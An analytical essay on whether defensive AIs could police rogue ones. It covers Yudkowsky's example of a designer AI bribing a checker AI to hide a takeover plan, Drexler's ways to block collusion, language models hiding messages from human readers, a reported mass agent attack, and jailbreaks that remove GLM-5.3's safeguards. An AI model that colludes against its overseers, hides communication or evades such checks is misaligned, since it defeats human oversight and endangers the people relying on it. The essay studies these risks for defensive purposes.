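In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and thinks the obvious outcome is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They wouldn't have to like each other, as long as each expected to get more from a deal than from a fight.

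In his example, people ask one AI to design molecular machinery and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer hides a way to take over the world in its design and commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through.

Let everything the two AIs could win be worth 1. Suppose the plot succeeds with probability *q* if the checker stays silent, and the designer then keeps its promise with probability *v*. Silence is worth *qv*/2 to the checker. If people give the checker a reward *r* for exposing the plot, as Brin proposes, it still does better by staying silent whenever *qv*/2 exceeds *r*.

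If *q* is 0.8 and the checker is 95 percent sure the designer will keep the promise, silence is worth 0.38, and people would have to offer more than a third of everything to compete. If the checker is only 5 percent sure, silence is worth 0.02, and a modest reward is enough. The result depends on whether the checker can trust the designer, and the AIs' different goals have no effect on it.

People could try to outbid the designer. If any two of the three parties could defeat the third and divide everything, no division would be stable. If the AIs agree to take half each, people can offer one of them 60 percent and keep 40. The excluded AI can then offer people more than 40 percent. Under this assumption, people would be as likely as either AI to end up on the winning side. *The Polarity Problem* similarly notes that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But a party that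 can't make or check promises is a poor coalition partner.

| Deal | What the other party must know about the checker | What the checker must know about the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and checker against people | It will approve the design and stay silent | The designer will hand over half after winning |
| People and checker against the designer | Its reports are true and leave nothing out | People will pay the reward and won't switch it off anyway |

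Yudkowsky thinks the AIs could meet the conditions in the first row by reasoning about each other's code. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this can work for simple programs. Two players each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each program can read the other's code before it moves. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise betray," both programs cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

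Modern AIs are much harder to read than that. *AGI Ruin* itself says that people have no idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers that make up such a system. Another AI would have to read them far better than people can, and know that the code it was shown was the code actually running. Yudkowsky is writing about AIs intelligent enough to do this, so the opacity of today's models doesn't refute his argument, but it does mean that the argument applies only above some unknown level of ability.

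The deal is also easier between copies of one model, because each already knows a lot about how the other will reason. This makes the shared flaws of similar AIs more dangerous. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a new AI in its plans, built so that the checker can see that the new AI will divide the universe between the two of them. The checker then has to trust only the new AI.

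In the second row, people can't read a superintelligence's code to find out whether it will keep its word. The checker also has reason to distrust people, since an AI today can't sue them for breaking a promise. Salib and Goldstein (Virginia Law Review, 2026) argue that current law will probably trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring legal claims, as corporations can.

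Legal rights would help an AI that checks other AIs trust that it will be rewarded, but they wouldn't help people judge its reports. These rights would also matter little to an AI that expects to be more powerful than the courts.

### Making collusion harder

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can arrange AIs so that collusion fails. He compared conditions that help conspirators with conditions that hinder them. He reprinted the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), noting that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had urged him to publish it around 1990.

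| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few AIs have to take part | Many have to take part |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | They have different histories or opposed goals |
| Any two of them can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
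| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack that shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks good engineering leads to the right-hand column anyway. An organization that wants reliable plans would have several AIs propose them and several others compete to find faults. People would choose among the plans with the help of AI advisers, and specialized AIs would carry out the chosen plans while others monitored the work. Each system would receive only the information it needed for its task and would have no memory of earlier problems.

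With nine checkers, the designer has to split the prize ten ways, so each checker's silence is worth at most *qv*/10, or 7.6 percent of everything instead of 38. *q* also falls, because any of the nine might report the plot. People can also plant fake offers. If nine out of ten offers are traps and the checkers can't tell which, the value of silence falls by another factor of ten, to less than 1 percent. A reward of 5 percent would then be enough to make reporting the better choice.

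Drexler has stressed that his argument does not assume any limit on the AIs' intelligence. An AI may be brilliant and still not know who else is in a plot, whether the plot is real or when to act. Yudkowsky's claim covers any sufficiently intelligent AIs, so to rebut it Drexler needs only some practical arrangement in which they fail to collude.

Yudkowsky replied that 20 entities much smarter than their designers would find a way to cooperate that the designers had not foreseen. Blocking messages between the AIs doesn't fully answer this, because he thinks they could predict each other and act on the predictions. Drexler's last condition, the lack of shared knowledge, is meant to stop that too. It requires people to control what an AI can work out about its situation, which nobody has shown they could do with a superintelligence.

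They also disagreed about what the controlled AIs would be for. Yudkowsky granted that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs would stop a stronger one built by somebody else six months later. Drexler answered that people should first use them to plan and build defenses, so that the stronger AI could do little harm when it arrived. This answer depends on the defenders' resources and on the offense–defense balance, and his argument about collusion doesn't show that either would favor the defenders.

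The main limit on applying Drexler's proposal to the policing argument is that his AIs work inside an organization that somebody designed. When open-weight models run on millions of machines, nobody decides which AIs can communicate or what they remember. There would be a great many AIs, as Drexler recommends, but a handful could launch an attack without recruiting the rest. Many would be copies of the same few models. Because anyone can download the weights, an AI could study a potential partner before approaching it, though it would still have to find out whether the partner was a modified version.

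A hospital or a government could still build Drexler's arrangement to get honest work from AIs it doesn't trust, which is useful for defense. But his argument gives no reason to expect the same honesty from AIs that strangers have set up.

### Three ways for AIs to fail together

Collusion is only one of the dangers of having many AIs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when AIs want the same outcome but get in each other's way, and conflict happens when they want different outcomes and fight over them.

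In their example of miscoordination, language models trained on different countries' driving rules failed to make way for an emergency vehicle, although all of them were supposed to let it through. Defensive AIs from different companies could fail to coordinate in the same way. One might isolate a hospital's computers to contain an attack while another was trying to install the repair over the network.

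On conflict, the report cites simulated international crises in which language models played the governments. The models tended to escalate, and in a few cases they used nuclear weapons. Such games are only a rough guide to what an AI would do with real authority, but they suggest a danger of rivalry that Brin's comparison with lawyers leaves out. Lawyers fight under rules that protect everyone else in the courtroom, whereas a war between two AIs could harm people even if neither AI had anything against them.

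The evidence on collusion includes an economic study of German gas stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by more than a quarter if both had adopted it, but did not rise if only one had. The programs would not have needed to communicate. A program that sets prices every day can learn that undercutting a rival leads the rival to cut its own price, and that both earn more if neither undercuts the other. Drexler warns about this combination of repeated decisions and visible actions.

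Hammond and colleagues also discuss experiments in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, so a person who reads everything two AIs write may still miss what they are telling each other. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined one attack outside the laboratory in July 2026. Because they all belonged to one company, the attack is weak evidence about whether rival AIs with different goals would do the same.

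### Losing without a rogue AI

People could also lose control even if every AI obeyed its owner and none conspired. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how this could happen in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In one of his stories, researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers make decisions. The software works so well that it replaces the staff, then the managers and eventually some chief executives, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind.

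The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until they no longer need human workers or customers. Nobody can follow what the whole network is doing. It gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to the same result whichever companies or AIs take part. If one company slows down to protect people, another takes its customers. If fully automated companies began with 1 percent of the economy and grew 10 percent a year faster than the rest, they would reach half the economy in about 48 years. If they grew 50 percent a year faster, they would reach half in about 11 years.

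One objection is that the companies in the story have human owners, who would not want to die of thirst. If their AIs really served them, the AIs would warn them and help them agree on limits. In that sense, Critch's story contains a failure of alignment. But an owner who acted on the warning alone would lose the company without preventing the harm, so the owners would have to act together, probably through governments. People have acted together to limit some kinds of pollution but have been much slower with others.

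Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments might not protect people, because economies, states and cultures serve people partly out of need for them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the bargaining power that came with them. The losses also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

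The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Retired people are a more hopeful case. They do little paid work, yet many countries support them generously, because they vote and because younger people expect to be old someday. Only voting would protect humans in the same way, because no AI will expect to become human.

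More AI police would not solve this problem, because the companies in Critch's story need not break any law. AIs could still help, for instance by showing voters where they were losing influence or helping governments negotiate limits. But those AIs would be advising people on how to restrain competition, which the policing argument relies on to keep AIs in check.

Hanson's retirees are also vulnerable here. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he proposed treating robots like foreigners and listed being outbid by the rich among the standard reasons people fear foreigners. His laws would protect people from theft but not from rising prices. Someone who owns shares in the automated companies might live very comfortably on them, but most people's main asset is their ability to work, which is worth little once a machine does the same job for less. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose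 raise a similar problem. Owning property would give AIs something to lose in a war with people, but it would also let them bid against people for land and electricity.

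## What a defending AI needs in computing power, permission and time

An AI that is loyal, free of shared flaws and willing to fight a rogue system may still lose because it lacks hardware, legal authority or a few days' warning. Premise 4 is that the defending side will have enough of all three.

Zuckerberg argued in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that when everyone has similar models, institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less. A government agency might run ten thousand copies of a model while a gang runs ten, and the agency could use its copies to search for weaknesses and read network logs around the clock.

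The letter applied this reasoning only to people who intend harm. Zuckerberg treated unintentional harm, in which he included most science-fiction catastrophes, as a separate category, and expected open models to reduce it because more people could inspect them. Computing power offers less reassurance against this kind of harm, because a system that goes rogue inside a leading AI company starts out next to some of the world's largest collections of chips. Zuckerberg also became less sure that everyone should have similar models. A year after the letter, he cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

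A country's total stock of chips also overstates what any one victim can use. Most are busy with paying work, and a hospital under attack has no right to use a bank's chips.

### What a law-abiding defender may not do

In a 2022 essay, *What Does It Take to Defend the World against Out-of-Control AGIs?*, Byrnes argued that a defending AI faces constraints that an AI outside human control does not. Because the defending AI works for people, it has to obey the law, get consent from anyone whose property it touches, keep its costs reasonable and avoid reckless experiments.

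The hospital's AI would face all four. It isn't allowed to break into the attacker's server. If the attack is spreading through a supplier's network, the supplier has to agree to a repair. Rebuilding the hospital's old systems might stop the next attack, but the money would have to come from patient care. An untested repair could shut down the intensive care unit, so someone will want to test it on a spare machine first.

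Byrnes also pointed out that some defenses would require actions no owner would authorize. Suppose the only sure way to stop a rogue AI from spreading were to wipe every badly protected computer it could run on. An obedient AI would not do this without its owner's permission, and the owner would be right to refuse. People who doubt that their AIs are aligned will restrict them further, which limits what even a well-behaved AI can do.

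The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* reaches a similar conclusion from liability law. It argues that even an AI capable of taking over the world would answer to people or companies that courts can hold responsible, so in practice it could not operate outside the law.

This problem is worse if striking first gives a large advantage. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that it does, even when every AI obeys its owner. Once self-improving AIs are widespread, an attacker could hide while its abilities grow exponentially, then strike. A law-abiding defender can't respond to an attack it hasn't seen. The post therefore predicts that the first groups with such AI will attempt a "pivotal act", a drastic step meant to stop anyone else from getting dangerous AI. If one succeeded, there would no longer be the many comparable AIs that the policing argument relies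 on.

Governments could relax some of these restrictions. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's approval, had removed hackers' backdoors from hundreds of private Microsoft Exchange servers without asking the owners first. A government could give defensive AIs standing authority to do the same. But the announcement came six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers had used, and the court's approval covered only computers in the United States.

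Obeying the law also has advantages that Byrnes's contrast leaves out. A legitimate defender can buy chips openly, hire people and warn other targets, while a rogue AI has to steal what it needs or trick someone into supplying it, and risks getting caught each time.

### One defense for everyone or one for each target

Whether greater hardware makes up for these handicaps depends heavily on the kind of defense. A simple formula from the economics of conflict makes the difference visible. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Let the chance that a defense holds be

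*D* / (*D* + *A*),

where *D* is the defender's resources and *A* the attacker's. Give the defender 100 units and the attacker 1, which is the sort of advantage Zuckerberg had in mind.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the defense holds |
|---|---|---|
| One defense that every target can copy | 100 / (100 + 1) | 99% |
| The same 100 units split over 1,000 separate targets | 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) | 9% at the target the attacker picks |
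| The copied defense against 100 independent attackers | 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times | 37% that it stops them all |
| The copied defense after the attacker doubles its resources daily for a week | 100 / (100 + 128) | 44% |

The first row fits a flaw in widely used software, where one repair works for every target. The comparison is still imperfect because someone has to install the repair on each machine, and a hospital whose scanners run on an old operating system may put that off for months.

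Anything that needs guards, equipment or skilled staff on site is closer to the second row. Water plants, for example, have different pumps and control systems, so securing one does little for the next. In that row, the defender has a hundred times the attacker's resources in total but only a tenth as much as the attacker at the site under attack. To get back to 99 percent at every site, it would need 99,000 units. A vaccine falls between the two rows because anyone can copy the design but each person needs a dose.

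The third row matters little for fraud, because a bank can refund the few victims. For engineered pandemics, a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 attackers gets through would be intolerable. Stopping all 100 with 99 percent probability would take about 9,950 units, roughly a hundred times the original budget. Publishing a model can give more defenders a copy, but it can also increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

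The last row shows how much harm comes from waiting for permission while a rogue AI keeps taking over other people's machines. A human gang rarely grows like that, so the delay in getting a court order usually does less harm in a misuse case.

### What changes when both sides spend more

In the formula, only the ratio of *D* to *A* matters, so if both sides spend ten times as much, the chance stays at 99 percent. Real conflicts often don't work this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the total matters too. This means that *k*, the number of dollars needed to cancel a dollar of attack in premise 5, can change as both budgets grow.

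Their main example is the search for flaws in software. A system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*,

or the number the attacker finds times the share the defender has missed. The table applies this to a system with 1,000 flaws.

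| Flaws the defender finds | Useful flaws if the attacker works as hard | Useful flaws if the attacker makes 1% of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

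The last column is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument. Even when the defender puts in a hundred times the attacker's effort, the attacker still has about one useful flaw in the first row and two or three in the second, and one may be enough. To be safe, the defender has to find nearly all the flaws, and a large lead over the attacker doesn't guarantee that. More powerful AI could help defenders reach the last row, but they would first have to get through the dangerous middle rows.

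The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. The second assumption favors the defender, since companies write new code all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defense would win in the long run if tools found most flaws faster than developers introduced them. The first assumption may favor the attacker. Highly optimized search tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which the attacker couldn't use once the defender repaired them.

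This is a point in favor of giving everyone similar models. If a gang and a software company run the same open-weight model in much the same way, the company's larger search will probably find any flaw the gang's does, though the company still has to search first and get the repair installed. Similarity is dangerous, however, when the AIs share a blind spot.

The case of separate targets resembles their model of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a disinformation campaign that made the German army guard many possible beaches. Larger armies on both sides would eventually have favored Germany, because only so many troops can usefully fight at one beach, and a big enough defender can put that many at every beach. There is no such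 limit on how many copies of an AI can attack a hospital at once, so a defender can't count on catching up just because both sides grow.

In missile defense, by contrast, more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because a ship probably can't fill the sky with interceptors without their getting in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target and a warship fires two at every incoming missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so one hits the ship if the attacker fires 4, and 100 hit if it fires 400, even though the ship fires two interceptors per missile in both cases. Firing more interceptors per missile helps a great deal. Ten per missile would let through only about one missile in a thousand if their failures were independent.

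Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, along with phishing and other ways of tricking people. Their models are therefore of little use for understanding two of the attacks that people most often fear from AI.

### Buterin's alternative to policing

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a way to avoid several of these problems. He was replying to a manifesto in which Andreessen called for faster technological progress in general. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but thought AI might overtake humans as the planet's dominant species. He wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up, and to favor those that protect people without concentrating power. He called the program d/acc, where *d* stands for "defensive", "decentralized" or "differential" and *acc* for "acceleration".

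In his follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says that such technology should keep people safe without assuming that the "good guys (or good AIs) are in charge," a sharp departure from LeCun. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could be five times worse than Covid. Air filters already slow the virus in most buildings, and people download an update that lets a pocket device detect it. About 60 percent wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months. AI helps in the background but doesn't have to find the culprit.

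Buterin later described this approach as preferring to "armor the sheep" over hunting the wolves. It largely avoids Byrnes's problem of permission, because a school can install filters in its own classrooms without anyone entering a stranger's computer. As long as someone has checked the filters, they work even if the school's AI is untrustworthy. Expense is harder to avoid because every classroom needs its own filter, as in the case of 1,000 separate targets. Buterin's answer is to make the equipment cheap and easy to copy.

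He also wants a way to pay for it. Software that protects everybody is hard to sell if anyone can copy it, and a program that avoids central control gives up some of the usual ways to make money. *d/acc* therefore calls for public funding of open defensive projects. People would judge small samples of work, and competing AI models would extend those judgments to the rest.

Buterin also proposes legal liability for the dangers of AI itself. Users, developers and companies that offer AI services could all have to pay for harm. More unusually, he would hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophic attack. The owner of a badly protected data center now bears only part of the damage it could do if hijacked, and the rule would give the owner a reason to prevent harm to others too.

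If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a century of complacent work. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. The approvals would work for every chip or for none, so a government could not easily exempt its own military.

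This plan is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's. The shutdown would spare consumer hardware, so during the pause a government would lose most of its advantage over a criminal with a few good gaming computers. Buterin accepts that because he wants to stop a runaway AI, which would need the big machines. He also calls the pause a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer now may run on a laptop in about five years. The filters and repairs would have to be in place by then.

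### Whether the armor would arrive in time

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the economy. In mid-2030 it infects most people with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attacker in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. In the same scenario, scientists cure cancer and aging by 2029. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

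He offered rough figures for airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3 and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease about as contagious as measles, which would otherwise spread from each patient to 15 others, would then spread to fewer than one on average and die out. The factors are guesses, and they multiply only if the measures don't overlap. Someone who stays home after a warning gains nothing from the filters at the office.

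Buterin did not expect a clean victory. A full biological attack by an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but a high chance that it would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a strong position. For the defenses to work at all, he named three conditions:

- Consensus-1 must not control the local authorities that handle physical security.
- It must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once.
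- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

He thought the first could go either way, depending on choices governments make in the next few years. He was more optimistic than most experts about hacking, because he thought developers with good enough AI could find every serious flaw before releasing a program (the last row of the software table). Against manipulation, he wanted each person to have a loyal AI running on their own device. It could be somewhat weaker than the AI doing the persuading and still protect that person, because the two would work together.

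The reply defends open models, but only as one part of the plan. Buterin wrote that hostility to open-weight AI becomes riskier if safety depends on nobody getting far ahead. But he did not think that publishing a model was enough to make speeding up the most advanced AI good. He still wanted to slow the arrival of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he supported alignment research and rules that make AI companies more transparent.

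Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin about open source and about the danger of betting everything on one dominant AI. His main objection, much like Byrnes's to LeCun, was that the AI 2027 scenario has no loyal AIs to hand out. He also thought that armor isn't always practical. Societies, for example, deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

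Even trustworthy defending AIs might be too far behind the attacker to stop it. Kokotajlo feared that AIs six months behind would lose, and he would have worried less if several companies were within three months of the leader. Open-weight models would rarely meet that standard, since they have trailed by three to eight months on most measurements. Kokotajlo also expected that the extra work of aligning an AI would alone delay a company by more than three months.

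Tom Davidson, who published his analysis of the self-improvement loop a year later, replied that six months may not matter much. He argued that taking over the world also requires factories and robots, which take years to build, so the defenders would have years too. This is persuasive if the attacker is an AI that needs people to keep its power plants running, but less so if the attacker is a terrorist, who needs no factories and can release a virus before most buildings have filters.

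The harder question is who would build the defenses in those years. Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that the best AIs in the scenario are on the same side, and that they could design bad filters if filters stood in their way. Davidson suggested having human experts make their own list of the 50 most promising defenses, so that a good idea missing from the AI's list would arouse suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that it would. He thought an AI could generously fund every defensive project except the few that would stop it, and people would argue about whether the omissions meant anything.

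Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't read Buterin's essay, objected to the general idea that defensive AI will keep pace. He asked where to find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects defenses to appear by themselves, but Buterin had already said in 2023 that they don't. His example was the ozone layer, a problem that eased only after countries signed a treaty to fix it.

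## Attack and defense in software security and biology

Premise 5 is that defense can win when both sides have comparable tools. Software is the best test because AI already does much of the attacking and defending there, and security companies count the results. Evidence from biology is more limited, and a repair there can take a year instead of a week.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

An attacker needs a flaw in a program and an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to break in. A defender must complete five steps, and a machine stays vulnerable until the last one is finished.

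| Step | How AI helps the defender | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Searches whole programs, including old code that people rarely read | Not much any more |
| Confirm and report it | Builds a demonstration that the flaw is real | Maintainers, often volunteers, have to go through the reports |
| Write the fix | Drafts it | Someone has to check that it breaks nothing else |
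| Ship it to users | Runs tests | Updates go out on a schedule |
| Install it | Helps least | Owners have to test the update and shut systems down to apply it |

AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. When the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) launched its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

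The median time to patch a software flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to the security company Tenable's (2026) summary of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. Exploiting a flaw was the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31 percent of the breaches.

Those 43 days matter more when attackers can build exploits faster. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites research from before the current models that put the average time to turn a flaw into an exploit at about three weeks. If an attacker starts work on the day the fix comes out, a company that takes 43 days to install it is exposed for about 22 days. If the exploit takes only two days to build, the same company is exposed for 41 days, nearly twice as long, even though it installs the fix no more slowly.

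### Many more flaws, and some more attacks

By mid-November 2026, organizations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft also attributes the volume to language models.

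The number of newly exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number of published ones. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of the year. That was 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45 percent. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4 percent, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, much the same as in the two years before.

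Flaws found with AI were no more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. He concluded that giving defenders more advanced models was more likely to help them than to help attackers, and that the evidence did not justify the level of alarm.

However, a steady 1.4 percent share can hide a rise in the number of exploited flaws. VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4 percent in November, but the total number of flaws had grown enormously. If the share held as the total passed 100,000, attackers had started exploiting roughly 1,400 flaws, compared with 495 in the first half of the year. The share also doesn't measure damage, since one exploited flaw may affect a single company and another a million.

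In Garrity's report, however, the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in 2026. Exploitation often comes to light months or years after publication, so the count for 2026 will rise. The data also stop at the end of June, when no open-weight model was as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

Defenders are finding flaws much faster than anyone fixes them. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, and it then published a ledger of what its models had found. In November, a critical VulnCheck review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, or about 22 for every one marked as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The true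 backlog may be smaller, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before the ledger records it, and Garrity had complained in the summer that Anthropic wasn't updating the ledger.

A backlog like this weakens the case for defense more than the exploitation figures do. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software, defenders eventually win because they find nearly every flaw, but the model counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. If it counted a flaw as closed only once the fix was installed, many defenders would still be in the middle of the curve, where both sides search hard and attackers can still use many flaws.

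### The PHP emergency

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws that defenders had found before attackers did. Security researchers discovered the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

But word leaked before the fixes were ready, and website owners feared that attackers with AI would need only hours. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

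Defenders of the policing argument can fairly count this as a success, at least for those five days. One repair worked for every website, which is consistent with premise 5. But the emergency measures also did harm, because a site that shuts out visitors to avoid an attack has already suffered part of the damage the attack would have done. The response also required people at thousands of organizations to drop other work, which is easier to do for one emergency than for one every week.

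### Attacks built from published fixes

When developers of open-source software publish a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The time between publishing the fix and shipping it to users is called the patch gap. In the past, few attackers could exploit this gap because doing so took a lot of skill and time.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could now do that work. They gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six versions of the Firefox browser came out, between September 17 and October 26. They allowed it up to 48 hours per version to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor.

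The model succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier experiments, after which each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A single flaw was not enough, because Firefox's other protections kept the page away from the visitor's files. Against the most recent versions, the model combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished one.

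The same method failed against Google's Chrome, on which the team also spent about $100,000. So the cost of an attack depends heavily on how the target was built and how its developers release fixes, and *k* may differ even between two programs that do the same job. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed against Chrome, and they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defense.

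The experiment also helped defenders, because the researchers told Mozilla, Firefox's developer, about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in the version released on October 27. The repair removed a link from the chain for every attacker who might have used it. Developers can narrow the gap further by keeping security fixes private until they ship. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but a week is still a long time if an exploit takes 12 hours. Private fixes are also only a partial answer, because models are getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code.

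### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The most disputed evidence about open-weight models and hacking comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 29, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete, sophisticated exploits by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because that model could do the same.

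Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post by someone who often argues for running models at home, lists the scores.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full takeover of a program, 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

If the 410 attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row about half the time, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better. On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Even success rates of 4 and 12 percent can be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

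In another exercise, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files on the visitor's computer. It later did much the same in Epoch AI's experiment.

The study's main criticism was of GLM-5.3's safeguards, which Fasano and colleagues bypassed between 64 and 100 percent of the time using simple techniques. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had described several layers of protection, and Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen list three: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring. Vonk puts the cost of removing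 the trained refusals at about $1,200. Epoch AI's team didn't have to remove anything. They described their work as a security exercise, and none of the companies that hosted the model for them, including Z.ai, blocked a request.

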